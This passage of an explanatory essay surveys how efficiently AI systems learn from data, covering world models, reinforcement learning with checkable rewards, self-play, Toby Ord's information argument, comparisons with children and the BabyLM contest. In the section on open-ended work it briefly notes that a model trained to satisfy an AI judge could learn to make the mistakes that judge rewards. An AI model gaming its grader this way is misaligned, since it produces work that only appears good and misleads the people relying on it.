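However, each of these programs learned a single game. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. A person who has mastered chess starts shogi with a large advantage, but AlphaZero started again from random moves and played another 24 million games.

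### Practising in imagination

Most work doesn't have exact rules that a program can use as a simulator. A program can instead learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The program then practises on these predictions, so it needs less real experience.

EfficientZero V2 does this for video games. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on 26 Atari games, with a limit of 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. The program learns to predict the game's next state and the reward, then searches through these predictions much as AlphaZero searches with the real rules. It also uses the latest version of its model to re-evaluate positions from earlier play, often judging them better than it could at the time.

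Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 on this scale, with a median of 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | On the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
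| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for more than a third of the average, so the median is a better summary. The program scored zero on Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns points only when it reaches the other side. Random play never achieved this, which probably explains the failure, because a program can't practise in imagination for a reward it has never encountered. A person can guess what to do from seeing the chicken and the road. Private Eye, a detective game with long gaps between rewards, presents a similar problem.

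Learning from little experience doesn't always take a huge amount of compute. On 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 and a rival method, TD-MPC2, averaged 741. EfficientZero V2 predicted 32 future states for each decision, while TD-MPC2 predicted 9,216. Wang and colleagues also found that EfficientZero V2's lead over other methods shrank as all of them got more experience.

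Minecraft is a harder test. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better and better tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a program called Dreamer became the first to find diamonds without any human data. Every copy its developers trained did so within 100 million steps of play.

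A later version, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It first learned to predict the video, then the players' actions and rewards, and finally practised inside its own predictions by reinforcement learning. In 1,000 hour-long attempts at the real game, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, but found a diamond only 0.7% of the time. An earlier OpenAI agent had learned from about 100 times as much video and rarely got beyond making sticks.

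The most promising result for robotics came from a separate experiment, in which Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all the video but gave them the mouse and keyboard records for only part of it. This matters because video is easy to find but rarely comes with a record of the controls used. On two measures of picture accuracy, training with 100 hours of records achieved 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all 2,541 hours, and training with ten hours achieved 53% and 75%. When the records covered only Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two strange-looking regions it had seen only in video without records.

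This experiment measured how well the model predicted video. The agent that found diamonds had the records for all 2,541 hours, so nobody has shown that an agent could find them with records for only 100 hours. Keystrokes are also much simpler than the forces a hand applies to a shirt. And the method needs a lot of compute, since the team trained its models on 256 to 1,024 TPUs.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objects to leaving out imagined practice when comparing machines with people. He says that if AlphaZero were shown to need only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess, and could have simulated the other 40 million or so internally, he would find this interesting but would still care about the 40 million. A person playing through a game in their head takes in hardly anything else, so imagined practice uses up time they could have spent learning from the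 world.

Byrnes's objection is a good one if the question is whether machines learn as people do, but it matters less for forecasting when a capability will arrive. He agrees that these methods help developers who have plenty of compute but little data. A robotics company, for example, has few hours of practice on real robots, and imagined practice lets it buy more chips instead of waiting for its robots to collect more data.

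### Learning from an automatic check

Language models can practise without a world model when a program can check their answers. This is called reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and it usually compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely, since each scored 0.75 above average, and the steps in the wrong attempts less likely, since each scored 0.25 below.

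If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000. Using more compute to make more attempts can therefore partly make up for a weak model.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model with very few training problems. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, which it attempted many thousands of times. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training it on about 1,200 problems instead gave the same score.

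Most of that increase came from the model learning to give its answers in the expected format. The remaining improvement was 8.6 percentage points, which is still a lot for one problem. To find a good problem, the team had first trained a model on the larger set and looked for problems on which its success rate varied widely. The base model had also already been trained on around a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

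*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) showed that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better still, and the method beat training on larger datasets. The mathematics problem contained no chemistry, so the model must have learned the chemistry earlier. The new training seems to have made it apply what it had learned more reliably.

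Other research suggests the same. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of training mainly sharpens reasoning the base model can already produce. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100. Training might raise its success rate to 60%, making it far more useful even though it could already solve the problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution in its subtitle as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". Those few decisions can still matter a great deal, because a 50-step proof fails if the model gets one step wrong.

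### Models that set their own problems

The model can also write the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one language model played two roles, setting programming puzzles and solving them. The puzzles came in three forms:

- given a program and its input, predict the output;
- given a program and its output, find an input that would produce it;
- given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

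A computer ran each program to check that it worked and to check the answers. The model earned no reward for setting a puzzle it always or never solved. Otherwise, the reward was one minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75. This pushed the model towards puzzles that were hard but possible.

The "zero" in the title means zero human-made problems. The models came from the heavily pretrained Qwen2.5 family, which LIMO also used. They could already write programs, whereas AlphaZero started from random moves, so "zero" means something very different in the two names. Models that began with more ability gained more. Average scores on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

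Language-model self-play is also less stable. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes several later systems that also start without human tasks, and reports that training tends to collapse unless something keeps it tied to reality. In Go, a player that improves automatically gets a stronger opponent, but a language model that sets its own problems can drift towards ones that are easy, pointless or wrong.

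In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two possible safeguards, a gate that decides which of the model's own problems it may train on and the reward for solving them. With a strict gate, training remained stable under every reward they tried, including one that rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself, regardless of the right answer. Without the gate, none of those rewards prevented collapse. Giving the problem-setter access to correct answers could make matters worse. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, the setter's clean problems helped the solver settle more quickly on answers that were consistent but wrong.

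Another problem is that extra compute soon stops helping. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by having the model that sets and solves problems also act as a guide, scoring each new problem. It gives higher scores to problems that are natural, clearly stated and might help with target problems the model hasn't solved yet. They tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In fewer than 80 rounds, the model passed the level where their best ordinary reinforcement learning was leveling off. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

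That is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do, since the range of problems the model could solve kept growing. It doesn't rule that view out, because the base model might have solved some of the same problems with as many attempts. Either way, it is impressive that extra training and problems it generated itself helped a model beat one almost 100 times its size. The smaller model still needed pretraining, a set of target problems and a proof checker.

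### How much a pass or fail can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this kind of training gives a model very little to learn from. In pretraining, the model receives the correct token after every prediction. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Later in training, the model can predict most of that information from the preceding text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits.

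In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before finding out whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result provides, on average,

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, but only 0.47 when *p* is 10% and 0.08 when it is 1%. The DeepSeek-R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a difficult mathematics competition, and an update in May 2025 used about 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a cautious figure for reasoning problems. For software tasks that take people an hour or two, he guesses a million.

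| Stage of training | Tokens per answer | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 1 | At most 16 bits |
| Late pretraining | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reasoning problems | 10,000 | At most 0.0001 bits |
| Long software tasks | 1 million | At most 0.000001 bits |

On these figures, a token late in pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information as a token spent on a reasoning problem. For long software tasks, the ratio is 3 million, and it will keep growing as developers train models on longer projects.

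The arithmetic is right, but several assumptions limit what follows from it. One is that each attempt ends in a single pass or fail. If a program is run against ten separate tests and the model learns the result of each, an attempt could provide up to ten bits. Ord considers partial credit but doubts that a model could use more than a few extra bits. Even ten bits per attempt would close only a small part of the gap.

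The calculation also treats all bits as equally valuable. Much of the information in pretraining is of little use. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. But whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always worth knowing. If a model already has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem and one of them works best, picking it out takes only about 10 bits. This helps explain how training on a single problem can achieve so much.

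Another limitation of Ord's measure is that it counts information that arrives from outside but not what a system can work out for itself. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training. A win, draw or loss provides at most 1.6 bits, so the results contained no more than about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. That was enough to produce one of the strongest chess players in history because AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out a training target for every move. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, and the hard part is calculating them.

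Mathematics resembles chess in this respect, since a theorem follows from its axioms. No model today can calculate a drug's side effects, so somebody has to observe them. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger for medicine than for mathematics.

Ord thinks the shortage of information will limit models' breadth more than their skill at the tasks they train on. Pretraining covered everything people had written about, so each new model had abilities nobody had planned. Reinforcement learning has tended to produce specialists. Ord recalls a DeepMind agent that was superhuman at Go but could not have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. He expects fewer unplanned abilities as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The results with a single training problem are slight evidence against his view, because training on mathematics also improved answers in other sciences. But those were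 test questions with definite answers, which makes them fairly similar to mathematics problems.

### Mathematics and open-ended work

By late 2026, AI had become very good at problems with checkable answers. An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers. The companies haven't published enough about how they trained these models to show how much rewards for checkable answers contributed. Still, we would expect this kind of progress if models can practise on as many problems as a developer can afford to run.

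Open-ended work has improved less. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but on the research tasks, which were graded by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

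In the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so they aren't claiming that AI has made no progress on open-ended tasks.

The lack of an automatic check is probably one cause of the gap. A developer can have another model grade the work, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that such a reward is only as good as the judge. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. A model trained to satisfy such a judge could get better at making the mistakes that the judge rewards. This is one reason developers still pay experts to write grading criteria.

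The gap may also exist because research reports take longer than most test questions and draw on knowledge that people seldom write down. The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that training choices matter too, so part of the gap may close without any new source of rewards.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI should learn mainly from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), they argue that models trained on human data will struggle to go beyond what people know, and that the best of this data is running out. They give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

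Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurable results in the world instead of people's opinions of an answer. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Human judges can reward only ideas they recognise as good, but rewards based on results can also reinforce unfamiliar ideas that work. AlphaGo Zero learned in this way, from winning games, that some moves professionals wouldn't have played were good.

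Sutton is much less hopeful about simulated experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from the world itself. Chess and formal proofs are exceptions because their rules are all a simulator needs to capture. Their warning is reasonable for a health assistant or a robot in a kitchen, though Dreamer 4 suggests that an imperfect simulator can still be useful.

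If Sutton is right, needing less data would matter more than it does now, because much of AI's learning would then have to wait for slow real-world results, as medical trials do. If a health assistant has to wait eight weeks to see whether an exercise plan has worked, 30 rounds of trial and improvement will take more than four and a half years, however many users or chips it has. A system that needed only ten rounds would take about a year and a half.

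## Reading the comparison between human and machine learning

People are the main evidence that a learner could manage with far less data. Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 12 hours a day, from birth to age 18, that makes

2,000 × 12 × 365 × 18 ≈ 158 million words,

or about 210 million tokens, in line with his figure of 200 million. Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 trillion, which is 200,000 times as many. Patel puts the gap at close to a million, which assumes a model trained on nearly 200 trillion tokens.

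The table adds two more comparisons, one for Waymo and one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. The figures for both come from a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, whose writer thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons.

| Skill | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million tokens by adulthood | 40 trillion tokens |
| Driving | 20 hours of practice | 200 million miles on public roads (Waymo) |
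| The strategy game StarCraft II | Less than a year to become competitive | 18 years of recorded human games, then 13,300 years of self-play (AlphaStar) |

The language figures compare how many words people and models take in, but not how much they learn from them. A leading model can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million tokens. Some of the 200,000-fold difference is therefore due to the model learning more subjects. Similarly, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, a much higher level than "competitive".

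For driving, the result depends on whether a teenager's earlier life counts as practice. If Waymo's cars averaged 25 miles an hour, their 200 million miles took 8 million hours, or 400,000 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice. But the teenager has already spent 16 years, about 93,000 waking hours, learning how objects move and what people are likely to do. Counting those hours cuts the ratio to about 86. Patel says at least a thousandfold gap remains even then. His figure fits Tesla better, since its customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would raise its ratio.

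### What evolution could have passed on

The genome is too small for evolution to have done the pretraining and passed the results on to each baby. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel gets 3 gigabytes by allowing a full byte per letter.) A model with five trillion parameters takes up about five terabytes at one byte per parameter, more than 6,000 times as much, and only part of the genome concerns the brain.

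Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning, including the brain's goals. Hunger, pain and curiosity work somewhat like the rewards in reinforcement learning. Curiosity can also help machines explore. The LessWrong essayist points to Agent57, a program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set. But Agent57 needed far more play than EfficientZero V2's two hours, so it doesn't show that curiosity reduces the amount of data a program needs.

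Whatever gives people their advantage must fit in a genome of only 750 megabytes, so researchers might be able to work it out. But it evolved through selection among a vast number of animals, each tested over a lifetime, and nobody knows how much compute a comparable search would take.

### Sight, sound and touch

Children also see and touch the things people talk about. The LessWrong essayist estimates how much information reaches a child's brain through the eyes by age 12:

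1 million nerve fibres × 10 bits a second × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

The factor of 1.2 allows for the second eye, which mostly sees the same scene. At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text carry 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child receives about 15 times as much. Yann LeCun had earlier estimated that a four-year-old receives 57 times as much information as a language model, but he assumed eight times as much information per fibre and less text.

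Patel estimates that a person takes in only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens across all the senses by adulthood, while the essayist's figure for sight alone works out at 600 trillion by age 12. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000 because researchers have no agreed way to count. A count of raw sensory input, for example, would include the hundreds of millions of bits a child receives while staring at a wall for a minute, even though the child learns almost nothing from them.

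Blind people offer a better test than any of these calculations. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of the information reaching the brain is visual. If so, a child born blind receives at most about 15% as much information as the text contains. People born blind are as intelligent as others, and Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind. This is strong evidence that the amount people see doesn't explain how quickly they learn.

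Blind children are weaker evidence against the senses in general, since they still handle objects, move around and hear people name things. The essayist also guesses that the other senses might double the total, in which case a blind child would lose only half of it. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That seems doubtful for the children of signing parents, who can also converse all day.

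Pairing words with pictures does help machines learn from little data. Researchers trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by a child called Sam, along with the words people said at the time. They tested whether it could pick out the picture of a named object, such as a ball, from a set of four. It was right about two thirds of the time, and the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics reports that a program trained on over 10,000 times more data did about as well. Wai Keen Vong, one of the researchers, said the network had no built-in clues about language, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. But the test pictures came from Sam's own videos, so the network was tested on familiar objects.

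### What people bring to a new game

An adult who starts an unfamiliar video game already knows a good deal about it. The figure that looks like a person is probably the player, ladders are for climbing, spikes hurt and keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues measured the value of this knowledge in 2018, in an experiment that the LessWrong essayist describes in detail. They took a simple game of platforms and ladders and removed the clues in different ways:

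- They turned recognisable objects into plain blocks, which hid their meaning.
- They added many distracting blocks, so that the important objects no longer stood out.
- They filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- They made things that worked in the same way look different.
- They rotated the game by 90 degrees, so that gravity pulled sideways.

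Most of these changes slowed people down a lot. Hiding the main clues about objects all at once raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising sequences of moves. A reinforcement learning program on a smaller, related game was largely unaffected when the meanings and objects disappeared, because it had never used them, but it slowed down when similar things stopped looking alike.

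Much of the human advantage in such games therefore comes from earlier learning. A comment under the essay cites further evidence for this, a system that learned Atari-style games from almost as little play as people need after its designers built in general knowledge of objects, physics, agents and goals. The system didn't use deep learning, so it doesn't show how a neural network could acquire that knowledge.

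Byrnes accepts that a teenager's earlier life matters, but doesn't think it fully explains the gap between human and machine learning. He asks whether any known learning method could produce a system that learns to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. He argues that if one could, somebody would have used it already, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

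The essayist replies that such a system might be too big for a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters. The essayist gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with a few additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That system would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of driving is also hundreds of times as much practice as a teenager gets, so even if this hopeful guess is right, the system would need far more training data than a person.

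### A larger network that replays its day

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion connections. If each counts as one parameter, the brain is 15 to 20 times the size of the largest current models, according to the estimates Patel and the essayist use. Larger models need less data, but under the Chinchilla formula a model 15 to 20 times larger still needs about a quarter as much, and even an infinitely large one needs more than a tenth, so size alone can't explain a 200,000-fold difference in data.

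However, a connection may not equal a parameter. The essayist cites an experiment in which researchers needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a single brain cell. Byrnes agrees that "the brain is a huge language model" is a coherent story, but he thinks it's wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life, and their circuits look nothing like those of a language model.

The brain may also get more from each experience by replaying it or imagining what else could have happened, as EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 do in games. A study of infant speech, *The First 1000 Days*, gives some evidence that replay matters. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026), researchers recorded family life in 15 American homes from a child's birth to about age three. For each of eight children, they built a separate network using the speech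 around that child, up to 6,600 hours for some. Each network received the speech in its original order and was trained to predict the next sound.

The first network had learned no words by the equivalent of its child's second birthday. The researchers then added a kind of sleep, in which they replayed a small selection of fragments to the network at the end of each simulated day, mostly from the last few days. With this change, the networks learned about 37 of the sounds of English in roughly 15 simulated months, and went on to recognise thousands of word forms.

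The recordings hadn't changed, so replay made the difference, and replaying a small selection should take little extra compute. But the networks learned only to recognise words, not to understand them. They also had an easier task than a baby does, because the researchers had transcribed the speech and turned it back into audio without noise or overlapping voices.

### Training on a child's share of words

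*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) reports a comparison by Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford. Toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 million to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, Frank said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". His comparison comes from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, not a new experiment, but a yearly contest called the BabyLM challenge tests much the same thing.

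Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track, or 100 million in another. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results. The best model, GPT-BERT, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden ones.

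| Learner | Words of training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One person | | About 90% |
| Twenty people's answers combined | | 96% |

Ten times as much text cut GPT-BERT's error rate from 19% to 14%. If errors kept falling at that rate, the model would match one person after about 1.3 billion words. Children have adult-like grammar by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words. The gap would therefore be about 25-fold. Matching the twenty people would take about 1.3 trillion words, a 25,000-fold gap. Two results are too few to support either projection, but the size of the gap clearly depends on which human score a model has to match.

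Models do worse on the rarer constructions that interest linguists most. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these, and barely beat guessing on how English forms questions. Training on 50 million words didn't improve its grasp of how questions are formed, which suggests that the problem isn't a shortage of the same kind of text.

The kind of text made surprisingly little difference. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia as it did after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children learn in different ways. They also object that most models are trained on the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Wilcox (2025) and the other organisers of the first contest were more positive. The contest showed that a model can learn robust rules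 of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not in the way a child does.

The 2025 contest drew 32 models but produced no large advance. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, on the average of the language tasks. GPT-BERT scored 63.0 and the best new entry scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner led GPT-BERT by one point. Some models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar but fell well short of both it and people on tests of understanding.

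Models trained on so little text also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is 12 to 25 times what a person encounters by adulthood, by Patel's estimate. The few-shot learning that makes current models look efficient therefore depends on training on more text than any person reads.

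The contest also tested the idea that children learn quickly because they take an active part in learning. The researcher Caroline Rowland says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* that children "seek out experiences", for example by crawling towards new toys or pointing at what interests them. One BabyLM track let a larger model correct or grade the learner's own writing. Its entries generally did worse than models that only read 100 million words. This is evidence against one way of teaching a language model, but weak evidence about children, whose conversations are about things they can see and want.

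*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese to the 2026 contest. Until then, all the main results had come from English.

### What the gap implies for dates

Byrnes expects someone to discover a learning method that needs far less data and compute than today's. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and uses data efficiency as a supporting argument. In his view, human-level AI could come soon after the discovery, without waiting for more chips or data, and trends in either would give little warning. His case would be much weaker if a scaled-up version of a current method passed his driving test.

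In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern (2024) suggests what such a method might look like. A developer would train an extremely large network on a small, varied dataset, changing its parameters in unusually big steps. Gwern expects the network to memorise little and perform badly until late in training, then generalise much better than current models. He proposes testing this with networks of several trillion parameters, but thinks the idea is unlikely to be right.

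Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that human-level AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Bouchard and Byrnes disagree less than it seems. Both think current methods lack something fundamental, and a missing discovery could come next year or in fifty years. Bouchard thinks more chips and text won't bring human-level AI much sooner until researchers make that discovery.

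AI that reached human level across most work while still learning inefficiently would be evidence against Bouchard. AI has already made some progress towards this in mathematics and programming. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 also shows that heavily trained models can adapt quickly to unfamiliar games, though it doesn't show that they can do the same in unfamiliar jobs.

The LessWrong essayist thinks known methods, including larger models, world models, replay and synthetic data, can close most of the real gap. Most of these use more compute for each piece of real data, so the date of human-level AI would depend largely on the supply of chips. The essayist expects training a human-level AI to take at least 1,000 times the compute of the best consumer graphics card.

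The essay's main example of a method that saves both data and compute was Lee and colleagues' training on moving patterns. Stern and colleagues have since cast doubt on that result, which makes the essayist's general rule look stronger. But Yang and colleagues' synthetic documents show that some data savings take little extra compute. The rule would fail if a method cut the need for data a hundredfold without using more compute, even in the largest models.

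One commenter on the essay expects models with up to a quadrillion parameters to reach human-level AI, even without a breakthrough in data efficiency. But the commenter thinks such an AI would learn deep skills slowly, and so doesn't expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence. If that's right, needing less data would have more effect on how soon superintelligence follows human-level AI than on when human-level AI arrives.

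Patel asks whether the gap matters for most office work, since developers can spread the cost of training over many uses. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would never be worth training, but a model may be. Suppose it costs $500 million to teach a model a skill. That adds 50 cents to the cost of each use if people use the skill a billion times, but $50,000 if they use it 10,000 times. A model that needed less data would therefore do little to speed up the automation of common tasks, but could make a large difference for rare ones.

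Many jobs mix the two. Patel thinks software engineering regularly involves problems unlike anything in the training data, and in June 2026 he offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028. If AI has taken over the unfamiliar parts of that work by then, while still learning as inefficiently as it does now, the gap with human learning will have mattered even less than he thinks.

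## Measuring how much past progress came from data

Each year, developers need less compute to train a language model of a given quality. If better data efficiency has sped up AI progress, some of this saving should come from models learning more from each token. In small experiments that tried to separate the causes, better data has contributed more than better models, but learning faster from better text doesn't mean a model has become better at learning.

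### Comparing models that perform equally well

To measure efficiency, researchers pick a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-2's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles, and check how much compute later models needed to reach it. A method that needs half as much compute has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2. The measured rate of progress depends on the level they pick. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved about every 6 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another model from 2019, halved about every 15 months.

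A twofold gain in compute efficiency can have several causes. The compute needed halves if a better design lets a model with half the parameters perform as well. It also halves if a model of the same size learns as much from half the tokens, either because the learning method improved or because the training text did.

Some savings in compute increase the need for data. Developers learned from the Chinchilla result to train smaller models on more text. Ho and colleagues calculate that this cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. This counts as progress in a record of compute efficiency, although the new models used more data than the old ones.

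Image recognition is a cleaner comparison because researchers kept using the same ImageNet photographs. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Better photographs can't explain the drop, but it also doesn't show that networks needed fewer photographs.

### An estimate from 231 language models

For text, Ho and colleagues collected published results from 2012 to 2023 and used 231 models in their analysis. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the model's size and its amount of data with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

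effective parameters = *N* × *e*^(*a* × *t*)

effective data = *D* × *e*^(*b* × *t*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date. If *b* were 0.7, for example, each token would be worth about twice as much every year as the year before. They then looked for the values of *a*, *b* and the other constants that best matched the models' losses.

In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of a little under threefold a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, although no pair of models in the collection shows a saving that large. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period. In the analysis, growth in models and datasets accounts for 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

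The formula has separate rates for parameters and data, so it seems able to show whether data efficiency rose. In its central estimates, effective data doubled about every 9 months, while effective parameters took almost 12 years to double. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that nearly all the progress in algorithms came from getting more out of each token.

However, neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, and the formula fits their lower losses almost equally well with more effective parameters or more effective data. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for one major change in network design, the central estimate for parameters became negative, which would mean models had been getting less out of each parameter. Only the combined rate is reliable. Even if the estimate for data were precise, the method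 couldn't distinguish better text from better use of the same text.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that separates the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the network's design, its starting parameters and the training settings.

The first recipe came from GPT-2 and the last from OLMo-2, an open model. The first dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet. Its makers trained a program to predict which text would improve a model, and used it to filter the data.

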